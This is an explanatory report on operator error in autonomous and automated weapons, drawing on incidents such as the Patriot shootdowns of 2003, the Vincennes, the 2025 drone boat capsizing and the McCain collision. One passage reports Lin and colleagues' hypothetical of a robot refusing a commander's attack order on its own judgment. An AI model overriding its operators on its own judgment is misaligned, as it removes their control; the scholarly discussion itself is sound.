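# Operator Error in Autonomous Weapons: Detection, Tolerance and Correction

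## What operator error means in an autonomous weapon

In June 2025 an operator accidentally released a drone boat's safety lock. An unintended action like this is the simplest kind of operator error. The term also covers failures to act and intended actions that turn out to be wrong for the situation or against the rules. Operator error matters more as weapons become more autonomous, because a weapon that acts by itself can do a lot in response to an error before anyone has a chance to correct it.

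An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses nearly the same wording but notes that states had not agreed on a definition. It places these weapons at the far end of a scale that begins with remote control. It also cautions that planning software may have advised on targets before launch, in which case a definition that starts at launch leaves out part of what can go wrong.

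People are involved in using an autonomous weapon, though the word "autonomous" can suggest otherwise. Before a mission, people enter the targets or kinds of target, draw the area in which the weapon may attack, and set the hour at which it has to stop. Someone then activates it, and while it runs someone may be watching a screen with a means of stopping it in reach. The operator is any of these people. UNIDIR similarly includes those who set the weapon's parameters and those who monitor it, "however distantly". Technicians who maintain the weapon fall just outside this definition. A technician who loads last month's map has made an error, but once the weapon is moving, the operator will encounter that error as a fault in the machine.

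### Who can still intervene

How much an operator can get wrong after activation depends on the arrangement between person and weapon. There are three usual ones.

Sometimes the operator has to approve each attack, which is called having a human "in the loop". *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, described the Predator drone as flying itself towards GPS coordinates while a remote operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release a missile. The Predator is therefore not strictly an autonomous weapon, but an army can run a fully autonomous weapon the same way. The operator can approve a bad target or reject a good one. The operator can also approve an attack that seems reasonable but is aimed at the wrong place because somebody mistyped a coordinate earlier.

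In other cases the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes the attack. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, searches, tracks, evaluates the threat and fires by itself. The crew's only remaining role is to stop it. The typical error is therefore an omission, in which the operator looks away or sees the problem but reacts too late. Wrongly stopping the gun may be the worse error on a ship, since it leaves the crew with a missile coming at them. Lin and colleagues asked how much time a supervisor would need to override a robot's decision to fire. They gave no figure, but observed that modern aircraft already move too fast for human deliberation and that a kill switch of this sort is used only after something has gone wrong.

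Finally, the operator may have no contact with the weapon after launch. Radio works badly under water, so many unmanned underwater vehicles surface from time to time to send and receive messages. A commander may also prefer silence. UNIDIR gives the example of one who values surprise above an operator's ability to watch the weapon and shut it down. Without contact, the operator can't approve a bad target or veto too late, but also can't correct errors made before launch, such as a wrong coordinate or an area drawn too wide. Even an entry that was correct at launch can become wrong if the scene changes while the weapon is under way. Whether that counts as operator error depends on what the operator could have foreseen. Setting a time limit of two days in a place where civilians come and go by the hour probably does count.

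A single weapon can also switch between arrangements. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the South Korean army, to guard the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. According to Lin and colleagues, either a soldier fires it manually or it fires in a fully automatic mode. An operator can therefore err by choosing the wrong arrangement.

### Kinds of error

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what had gone wrong between the intention and the action. A sentry gun that guards a border fence and has both a manual and an automatic setting can illustrate his scheme.

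A slip is the right intention carried out wrongly. The soldier on duty means to press the button that holds fire but presses the one beside it. The release of the drone boat's lock belongs here if it was simply an accident of the hand. A lapse is a step left out through a failure of memory or attention. The soldier should close off a sector of fire whenever a repair crew walks out to the fence, but the phone rings, and the sector stays open. A mistake, in Reason's narrow sense, is a wrong intention carried out as planned. The soldier watches a figure on the camera, concludes that it is an infiltrator and approves the shot, but the figure is a farmer.

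Reason kept deliberate violations apart from all of these, because the person knows the rule and breaks it. Some violations are shortcuts, as when a sergeant who is short of people leaves the gun in automatic overnight, against standing orders. A designer may be able to discourage these, for instance by making the permitted way less tiresome. An officer may instead want to commit a crime with the gun. Lin and colleagues discuss the rogue officer who overrides a robot's programming, and treat him as a problem for training, organisation and technical safeguards together.

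Human-factors researchers add the mode error, an action that would be right in one mode of the machine but is taken while the machine is in another. Suppose the soldier swings the gun towards a returning patrol to look at it through the sight. This is harmless in manual mode, but in automatic mode the gun may fire. The soldier was wrong about which mode the gun was in, though the movement was intended and the plan was sensible for the mode the soldier had in mind. When the gun does something its operator did not expect, researchers call this automation surprise.

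These distinctions matter because different errors need different remedies. A hinged cover over the fire button will stop many slips. It will not protect the farmer, because a soldier who is convinced that he sees an infiltrator will lift the cover, and will answer yes if the screen shows "Are you sure?"

### Whose fault, and whose design

UNIDIR takes its definition of failure from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which lists human error, failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions and software coding errors as separate causes. A workable way to tell operator error from machine fault is to ask whether the weapon handled its input as its designers intended. If it did, and the input was wrong, the failure is an operator error, and if it did not, the failure is a machine fault. The malfunction of a semi-autonomous South African army cannon, which killed nine of the army's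 own soldiers in October 2007, was a machine fault as Lin and colleagues describe it.

Many cases fall between operator error and machine fault. *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat* (Harmon and Gage, 1984) describes what happens when a system's designer and its user understand the job differently. The system behaves as the designer intended and nobody presses the wrong button, but the user gets something he neither wanted nor expected. UNIDIR finds the same pattern in aviation, where aircraft have had accidents with a correctly functioning autopilot because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what it was doing. A harm can also have several causes. Lin and colleagues borrow from liability law the idea that one party may bear 10% of the responsibility for a harm and another 90%, and they note that an owner's instructions to a robot can be the main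 cause or only a contributing one. An investigator who must choose between "operator" and "machine" will often have to leave out part of the cause.

The most important of the in-between cases is design-induced error, in which the interface makes the error likely. If the only sign of automatic mode is a small lamp at the edge of the console, other soldiers will eventually make the same mistake as the one who swung the gun towards the patrol. A rough test is whether anyone would be surprised if another competent, rested operator made the same error at the same console. If not, replacing the operator is a poor remedy.

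A designer can introduce such errors while trying to remove others. The philosopher Robert Sparrow mentions control units modelled on PlayStation and Game Boy controllers because recruits already knew how to use them. Familiar controls should reduce slips, but Sparrow also cites reports that operators tended to treat the work as a video game, which would worsen their judgement about when to shoot. His evidence is a few remarks in the press from trainers and an analyst, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the trade-off is plausible. Automation can also remove some errors and introduce others. UNIDIR warns of the "substitution myth", the belief that added automation simply replaces human input or human failings. Automation usually changes what the human has to do, and it may make the remaining work harder.

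A fair objection is that someone with enough ingenuity can blame any error on the design. Lin and colleagues insist that engineers can only do so much, since users will do all sorts of things with a robot and have to answer for those choices. That seems right about responsibility, but it is less useful as advice to a designer. It can be true both that a soldier pressed the wrong button and that the designer put the two buttons side by side, but the designer can change only the layout.

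### What early writers asked of the robot

Little has been written about the idea that a military robot should cope with its own operator's errors. Three texts come close, but readers can easily read more into them than they contain.

Harmon and Gage, of the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, presented their paper at EASCON, an electronics and aerospace conference, in September 1984. They wrote that a reliable robot performs its task within the expected time when the task is within its capabilities, and tells its user when it can no longer perform it. To do this, the robot must recognise its own inability. The requirement is a good one, but the means they list for meeting it are careful design, reliable components, redundancy and self-repair, all of which deal with faults in the robot. If a user typed in the wrong grid square, a robot that met the requirement perfectly would drive there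 and report no problem, because it was able to do the task.

They do recognize that users can make errors. A commander who equates a squadron of six robotic "microtanks" with one platoon of infantry, they wrote, will use the squadron like a platoon of infantry, which may not suit it. In Reason's terms, that would be a mistake. They hope that users will gain an accurate understanding through experience and that robots will fit the doctrine of the day. They don't require the robot to detect that its commander has misjudged it.

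Lin and colleagues come closer, with a scenario in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside, and it refuses because its instructions are to minimise civilian casualties. The order is legitimate as far as the commander knows, so the robot has caught an operator's mistake. They leave open whether the robot or the officer should prevail, and who would answer for what followed. Elsewhere they argue that a robot programmed with the laws of war would refuse immoral orders, and also that a robot with what they call a "slave morality", meaning no final goals of its own, could not intentionally disobey. These claims are consistent only if the laws of war rank above the commander in the robot's program, which seems to be what they intend. A refusal on that basis protects people whom the law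 protects, but it would not catch a lawful order that is merely wrong, such as an attack on an empty bridge when the commander meant the next one upstream. Their main safeguard is long testing in stages until the robot's mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's, which measures the robot's mistakes rather than the operator's.

Sparrow addresses designers and says more about the operator. He argues that unmanned systems must be as safe to operate as comparable manned ones. When a human has to judge whether a target is legitimate, the system must provide enough information for a reliable judgment, if necessary from independent sources. The interface should "facilitate killing where it is justified and frustrate it where it is not", though he concedes that designers cannot make that distinction for each action or prevent deliberate misuse by an ill-motivated operator. Following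 the researcher Mary Cummings, he worries that operators will rely on automation more than they should, a problem now called over-trust. He also wants operators to have a realistic idea of what their system can do. His reason is their mental health rather than error prevention, because people who wrongly believe that they could have prevented a death will live with regret.

Sparrow points out that remote operators are in no danger themselves, so designers can include checks that a soldier under fire would have no time to make. The exception is when other friendly troops are at risk and the decision cannot wait. Having time to check gives operators much of what they need to catch a mistake. Sparrow does not, however, require that a system withstand a wrong command.

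A design could meet such a requirement in four ways. It can absorb the error, so that a wrong press or number does not lead straight to harm and someone can still correct it. It can detect the error by comparing what the operator did with other information about the mission, the place and the rules. It can alert the operator clearly and early enough for them to act. It can also refuse the command, which is the hardest to justify because the operator may have been right.

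## Operator errors on record in automated weapons

Few of the weapons in the public accident record were autonomous. Most were automated or guided weapons whose crews still chose when to fire, and the drone boat in the clearest recent slip carried no live weapon. The cases are still useful because their operators did tasks that operators of autonomous weapons also do, such as releasing a lock, setting a mode, entering a position or judging a symbol on a screen. The record overrepresents errors with serious results, such as a capsized boat or a death, because an error that a colleague catches in time usually leaves no trace. The cases can therefore show how errors get through, but not how often operators make them.

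### A lock released from the dock

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test under Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones in about two years. The drone boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. They can run autonomously or by remote control, and their missions include strikes, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Replicator's managers were not yet willing to put live ammunition on an unmanned boat, so the test involved autonomous vehicles rather than autonomous weapons.

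The journalist Katrina Manson gives the fullest account of the accident in *Project Maven* (2026). Isegoria reprints the passage in a blog post, *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The drone boats' engines were in neutral, and nobody was supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then inadvertently sent one boat a message that released the lock on its autonomy mode.

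The boat lurched forward while still tied to a towboat. In autonomous mode, it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It sped off, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the towboat's captain into the water. Then it turned and came back towards him fast, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own boat in the way while a third towboat picked the man up. The incident lasted about three minutes.

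Manson calls this a "fat-finger mistake", which in Reason's terms is a slip. That probably describes the operator's error correctly, but the slip may not be the whole cause. The lock existed to prevent a switch into autonomy, so releasing it should only have made the switch possible. Something else then turned the autonomy on, and her account doesn't identify it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. In August 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. Most likely, the operator slipped and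 the software made the effects of the slip worse than they should have been.

It is not clear what the operator's screen showed. The towboat's captain could see that something was wrong but had no way to take control of the drone. A check on the drone's position might have caught the error earlier, since a drone still inside the harbour should not accept the command.

Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and made the boats display their current mode prominently. The Navy held a safety stand-down, and rival companies began to share safety lessons. In a second accident in July, one drone boat stalled and another ran over it. Reuters found that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said that the operator on the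 dock was not its employee. The new button should prevent a repeat of the same slip, but neither it nor the display would let a towboat captain stop a drone that is already moving.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

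During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. The two against allied aircraft killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls this 18% rate of friendly fire unacceptable.

A Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot crew fired at it, believing it was an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, attributes the launch to the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide. Although Patriot was an automated weapon, a person made the final choice in this engagement.

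The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and a descending Tornado with a silent IFF set met them. The crew followed the rules of engagement but wrongly believed that the target was a missile, an error of the kind Reason calls a mistake.

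Several things could have corrected that belief. The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure, so the airmen didn't know that their aircraft wasn't answering friendly queries. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode before the engines started. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry thought that this might explain the missing codes and counted their absence as a contributory factor. That finding is less certain than the others, because a power failure that disabled the whole IFF set would have disabled the simpler code too.

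According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft. They included an IFF check between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning that works for all types of failure.

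The second shootdown, on 2 April, followed from a precaution taken after the first. According to Hawley, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a second look at each target. Then radar interference produced a false track that resembled a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries only to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

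This time Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon, and the director's order was a mode error, since it would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Under the precaution, standby was what kept the batteries from firing, so an ordinary order to get ready had become an order to fire, and nothing in its wording showed this.

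An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18, because as far as they could tell, they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

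### Why so few errors made up so many of the shots

Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft relative to the number of sorties they flew, even though the rate of 18% suggests that it often mistook friends for enemies. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot faced nine enemy missiles, a ratio that the board rounds to 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000.

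It is hard to keep the share of wrongful engagements low when friendly sorties far outnumber enemy missiles. If each of the 41,000 friendly sorties has a chance *p* of ending in a wrongful engagement, and all nine real missiles draw fire, the expected share of engagements that are wrongful is roughly 41,000*p* / (41,000*p* + 9). With *p* at one in 20,500, this gives 2/11, or 18%. To bring the share down to 1%, *p* would have to fall to about one in 450,000. The model is crude, because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several, but it shows why a crew can have good reason to trust a classification that is almost always right and still be wrong in a substantial fraction of the cases where they fire.

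The operator's approval lowers that share only if the operator knows something that the software doesn't. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado knew very little beyond what their own equipment showed them. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because the links that would have let air-defence systems share and compare their tracks were missing. The board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resources to fix it.

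Hawley traces the problem back much further, to Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s from which engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is cluttered and the consequences of a wrong classification are different. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. The Army came away impressed, and trust in the mode grew.

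In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot's tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully fix these faults, and the operators' training did not cover the warnings.

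Hawley has a stake in this story because he wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about its use of automation. He is also the source for the report that a member of the investigating team later said the paper had "predicted everything". But the Defense Science Board agreed with him on the main points. It criticised Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operating protocol, and asked for more operator control.

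The Army eventually introduced a control called Weapon Safe, so that operators no longer had to keep launchers on standby to prevent them from firing. Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications.

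Immediately after the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Stricter limits on firing can reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target but increase the risk of failing to stop an attack on the people the weapon protects.

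### Two cruisers that misread friendly or civilian aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had most of the information they needed to avoid the mistake. The ship's combat system, Aegis, automated much of the tracking, but the captain made the decision to fire.

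The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded Aegis data that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. One crew member had reported a military code. The investigators attributed this to his leaving his IFF equipment set to the range of the airport from which the Airbus had taken off, so that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. This looks like a lapse. The belief that the Airbus was descending is harder to explain, and the investigators pointed to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

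The captain's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to read successive altitudes from a smaller console and compare them. Reading two altitudes aloud might have been enough to tell which it was. When Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report, he recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" directly on the large screens. The Navy also funded a long research programme on decision-making under stress.

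In December 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking returning jets for incoming missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. Here too people decided to fire, with automated equipment. The ship's IFF had failed and the watchstanders did not know it, so the lack of a friendly reply looked like evidence of an enemy. A prominent warning of the failure could have corrected this, and so could a call to the aircraft carrier that was recovering its jets at the time. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the captain was wrong to fire, but it also blamed a lack of joint training and poor cohesion across the carrier group.

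In both the Gettysburg and Tornado cases, equipment had failed and the people who relied on it carried on as though it worked. The failure was in the ship's own equipment in the first case and in the aircraft's in the second. An operator who gets no answer to a query needs to know whether the query went out and whether the other side was able to reply.

### Positions that changed without the operator noticing

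Less often, an operator uses a device as usual, unaware that its state has changed. On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan was directing a B-52 bomber against a Taliban position. The *Washington Post* reported the following March that he had worked out the target's coordinates on a handheld GPS receiver and then changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position. He read those coordinates to the aircraft, and a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb hit his own side, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

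The bomb was guided but had no part in choosing the target, and it seems to have gone where the controller sent it. The screen showed valid coordinates in the proper format, so to notice the error he would have had to remember that they should have been different. Comparing the target with the controller's own position would have exposed the error at once, because the two were the same. An official told the *Post* that the services had a training problem and needed to make sure that people understood what the receiver did after a battery change. That was true, but operators would have needed much less training if the receiver had come back on with an empty target field.

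On 8 January 2020, the operator of an automated Iranian short-range air-defence system fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. If that account is correct, the departing airliner appeared to be approaching from another direction. The authority also reported that the operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval.

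The unit failed to realign its radar when it moved, then misidentified the target and breached procedure. A radar that gave no bearings until it was realigned could have prevented the first error. A working link to the coordination centre might have caught the other two, and closing the airspace would have kept the airliner away. This account deserves some caution because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions in which it happened. The best-known international response, Canada's Safer Skies initiative, addresses the risk to civil flights over conflict zones but does not cover radar alignment.

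Target data can also become outdated. Press reports attributed the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026 to old target data that people had entered. If so, the weapon was guided to a place people had selected, and the operator's display would have shown it as an approved target. Checking a recent image of the site, or setting an expiry date on the entry, could have exposed the error. Because this explanation rests on press reports, it is weaker evidence than the published inquiries into the Tornado or the Vincennes. Calling the failure an operator error also stretches the term, since whoever failed to update the entry may never have had contact with the people who launched the strike.

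### Whether to blame the crews

Investigators have often focused first on the crew's conduct. Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and looked for the cause among the people who misread it. The Army wanted to reprimand the tactical director, and the Navy found that the captain of the Gettysburg had made the wrong decision.

In *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software make accidents more likely. If officials lock in the requirements early and programmers hear little from the people who will use the system, an awkward display or a dangerous mode can remain in the system until a crew encounters it in combat. His cases include the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew were confused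 about which console controlled the steering.

Hawley's evidence supports much of this. He describes the Pentagon's usual practice as an "irreversible waterfall" that runs from detailed requirements through development and testing to use in the field. His team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the Patriot crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Even the Army board that wanted the reprimand said that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", which is a weak reason to blame the crew.

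Software was not the only cause of these errors. The Tornado's faulty IFF set and the battery's missing radio equipment were failures of hardware and logistics. The same Patriot software was also in use during nine engagements of real missiles, so a flaw in it can't by itself explain why two others went wrong. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes that was following the same airliner, judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is imperfect because his crew had different equipment and were not in a gunfight, but it suggests that the error was avoidable with the information available at sea that morning.

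If the fault lay mainly with the crews of 2003, better-prepared successors should have stopped making their errors. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot's software, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations for which nobody had trained them. By then the training covered the 2003 shootdowns, so these operators had a warning that the tactical director never got, but the Army had not made the training much longer.

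## How automation surprise leads operators into error

People can know a system well and still lose track of what it is doing at a particular moment. Airline pilots typically have thousands of hours of practice with their automation, and it still surprises them about three times a year. This makes it less puzzling that Patriot operators kept repeating the errors of 2003 after the Army changed their training.

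*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) defines an automation surprise as the end result of a difference between what the crew expected and what the system did. The crew discovers the difference only when it notices strange behaviour, and by then the difference may already have had serious consequences. An operator can therefore act on a mistaken understanding of what the system is doing for some time before being surprised.

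### From a hidden change to a wrong action

Automation surprise usually leads to error in four steps. First, the machine changes state, perhaps because it has reached a target value or because someone at another console has sent a command. Second, the display does not show the change clearly. Third, the operator, still assuming the old state, does something that would have been right in that state. Fourth, the machine responds unexpectedly, and the operator misreads the response, often as a breakdown, and may make things worse by trying to fix it.

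Operators can discover a change in the automation long after it happens. In June 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and estimated the ship's position from speed and heading alone. The only signs were a one-second beep and a few tiny characters on a screen in a room behind the bridge. The officers relied on those positions for more than a day, until the ship ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was.

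De Boer and Dekker list three conditions associated with automation surprise: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, it gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and the user's mental model of how it behaves has gaps. Training can fill some of these gaps, but an officer still needs feedback to learn that a cable has come loose.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes mode error as a breakdown between person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system in which the same input does different things in different modes. A designer can therefore reduce mode errors by making the mode easier to follow or by having fewer modes. A control that always does the same thing can't cause a mode error, but few weapons are simple enough to have only such controls.

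### How often pilots are surprised

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of the flight management system, a cockpit computer that can fly a route the pilots have entered. Sarter and Woods (1993), working for NASA, collected difficulties with the system that pilots had reported or observers had seen. They then ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing.

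In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, Sarter and Woods write that pilots reported being surprised when the system changed mode without a command, either because the aircraft had reached a target state or because the system had stepped in to protect it. For instance, an autopilot climbing at a set rate switches modes by itself as it nears the chosen altitude, so that it can level off. The change is useful, and the pilot asked for the altitude, but nobody pressed a button when the mode changed.

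In both studies, Sarter and Woods found that pilots became proficient at standard tasks through training and line experience. But even pilots with considerable experience had trouble tracking the system's status in some situations and had gaps in their understanding of how it worked. The researchers attributed these problems partly to opaque interfaces. Ordinary flying may hide the gaps, because a pilot who uses the same few functions every day has little chance to learn what the others do.

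The survey by De Boer and Dekker measured how often surprises occur on routine flights. It drew 200 replies from Dutch airline pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours. The questionnaire asked them to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described a case. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise* (2017), reported from the same survey that a pilot has about three such surprises a year, or roughly one every 110 flights for a pilot who makes the sample's median of 28 flights a month.

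In 90% of the cases of automation surprise, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. This is reassuring about airliners, which usually have a second pilot and plenty of height and time. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because a surprised operator may have only seconds before an attack that nobody can undo.

De Boer and Dekker also used the answers to compare two explanations. In the first, operators become complacent, trust the machine too much and stop paying attention. In the second, they try to make sense of a complicated situation with an incomplete understanding of the automation, and revise their picture when the evidence no longer fits. The answers seemed to support the second explanation. After the surprise, 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much as before. The pilots noticed the problem themselves in 89% of cases, while an alerting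 system revealed it in 7% and a colleague in 5%.

These figures are weaker support than they look. Pilots can only describe surprises they noticed, so the survey leaves out the unnoticed ones, which would best fit the complacency explanation. The reported causes are also hard to interpret. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker take this as a sign that the pilots had misunderstood a working system, because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. That is plausible, but nobody checked the individual cases.

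The paper's 12% figure for over-trust also makes it look rarer than it was. Pilots cited over-trust 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 reasons they listed but 21% of the 180 surprises. The figure for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems is 19%. If that is a share of the surprises, as the 63% for malfunction must be, over-trust was slightly more common than lack of knowledge. The survey is good evidence that experienced operators are often surprised, but it doesn't establish why.

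### The USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. No weapon was involved, but the accident shows how a military crew can lose track of an automated system that is working properly. The US Navy's report, published in *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, records what happened at the controls almost second by second.

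At 05:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" station, to take over the speed. At 05:20:39 steering control moved to the lee helm instead. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course, and the transfer moved it back to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned his wheel, but nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering.

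The steering still worked, but nobody on the bridge realised that the lee helm had control of it. Each man's screen named the station in control, but according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, journalists who investigated the accident for ProPublica, the name appeared in a small box of green text only a little larger than 12-point type. The officers sent for sailors to man an emergency steering position at the stern, which made sense for a breakdown but took time they didn't have.

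In a second hidden change, the throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts, which had been working together, separated while control of them passed to the lee helm. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor there slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving at close to 20 knots for over a minute, which roughly doubled the rate of the turn. The ship was still swinging left even though the captain could see that the rudder was centred.

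The sailors at the stern then took control of the steering without checking the rudder order on their console, which was set to 33 degrees left. This pushed the ship further into the turn. The tanker hit her at 05:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the first transfer. In those minutes the crew had failed to notice which station was steering, whether the throttles were linked, and what rudder order was set at the stern.

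How the steering moved is less certain. All three sailors at the controls denied touching anything that could have moved it. But the system's logs showed no malfunction, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken the steering unintentionally, which would mean the accident began with an ordinary slip.

In its usual mode, the system would have stopped that slip by requiring both stations to confirm a transfer of steering. But the captain had ordered a backup mode, in which any station could take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. He preferred it because the system had been giving frequent steering alarms, most of them false, and the backup mode seemed to give him more direct control. Miller and colleagues report that neither he nor the Navy clearly understood the risk.

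The Navy put most of the responsibility on the captain and the crew's lack of knowledge. The NTSB agreed that training was inadequate, and found that the sailors were badly short of sleep. But it also found, in one of 27 conclusions reprinted by PassageMaker, that the design of the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". The board concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing a single emergency button that returned steering to the bridge. That is strong evidence of poor training, but the button only helps a sailor who suspects that another station has the steering, or who follows the emergency drill without knowing which station has it. The Navy has since decided to bring back physical throttles, whose positions a sailor can see and feel.

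### Searching a design for mode confusion

Engineers can look for traps like these before they build a system. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, describes one method, and John Rushby's *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002) describes a similar one.

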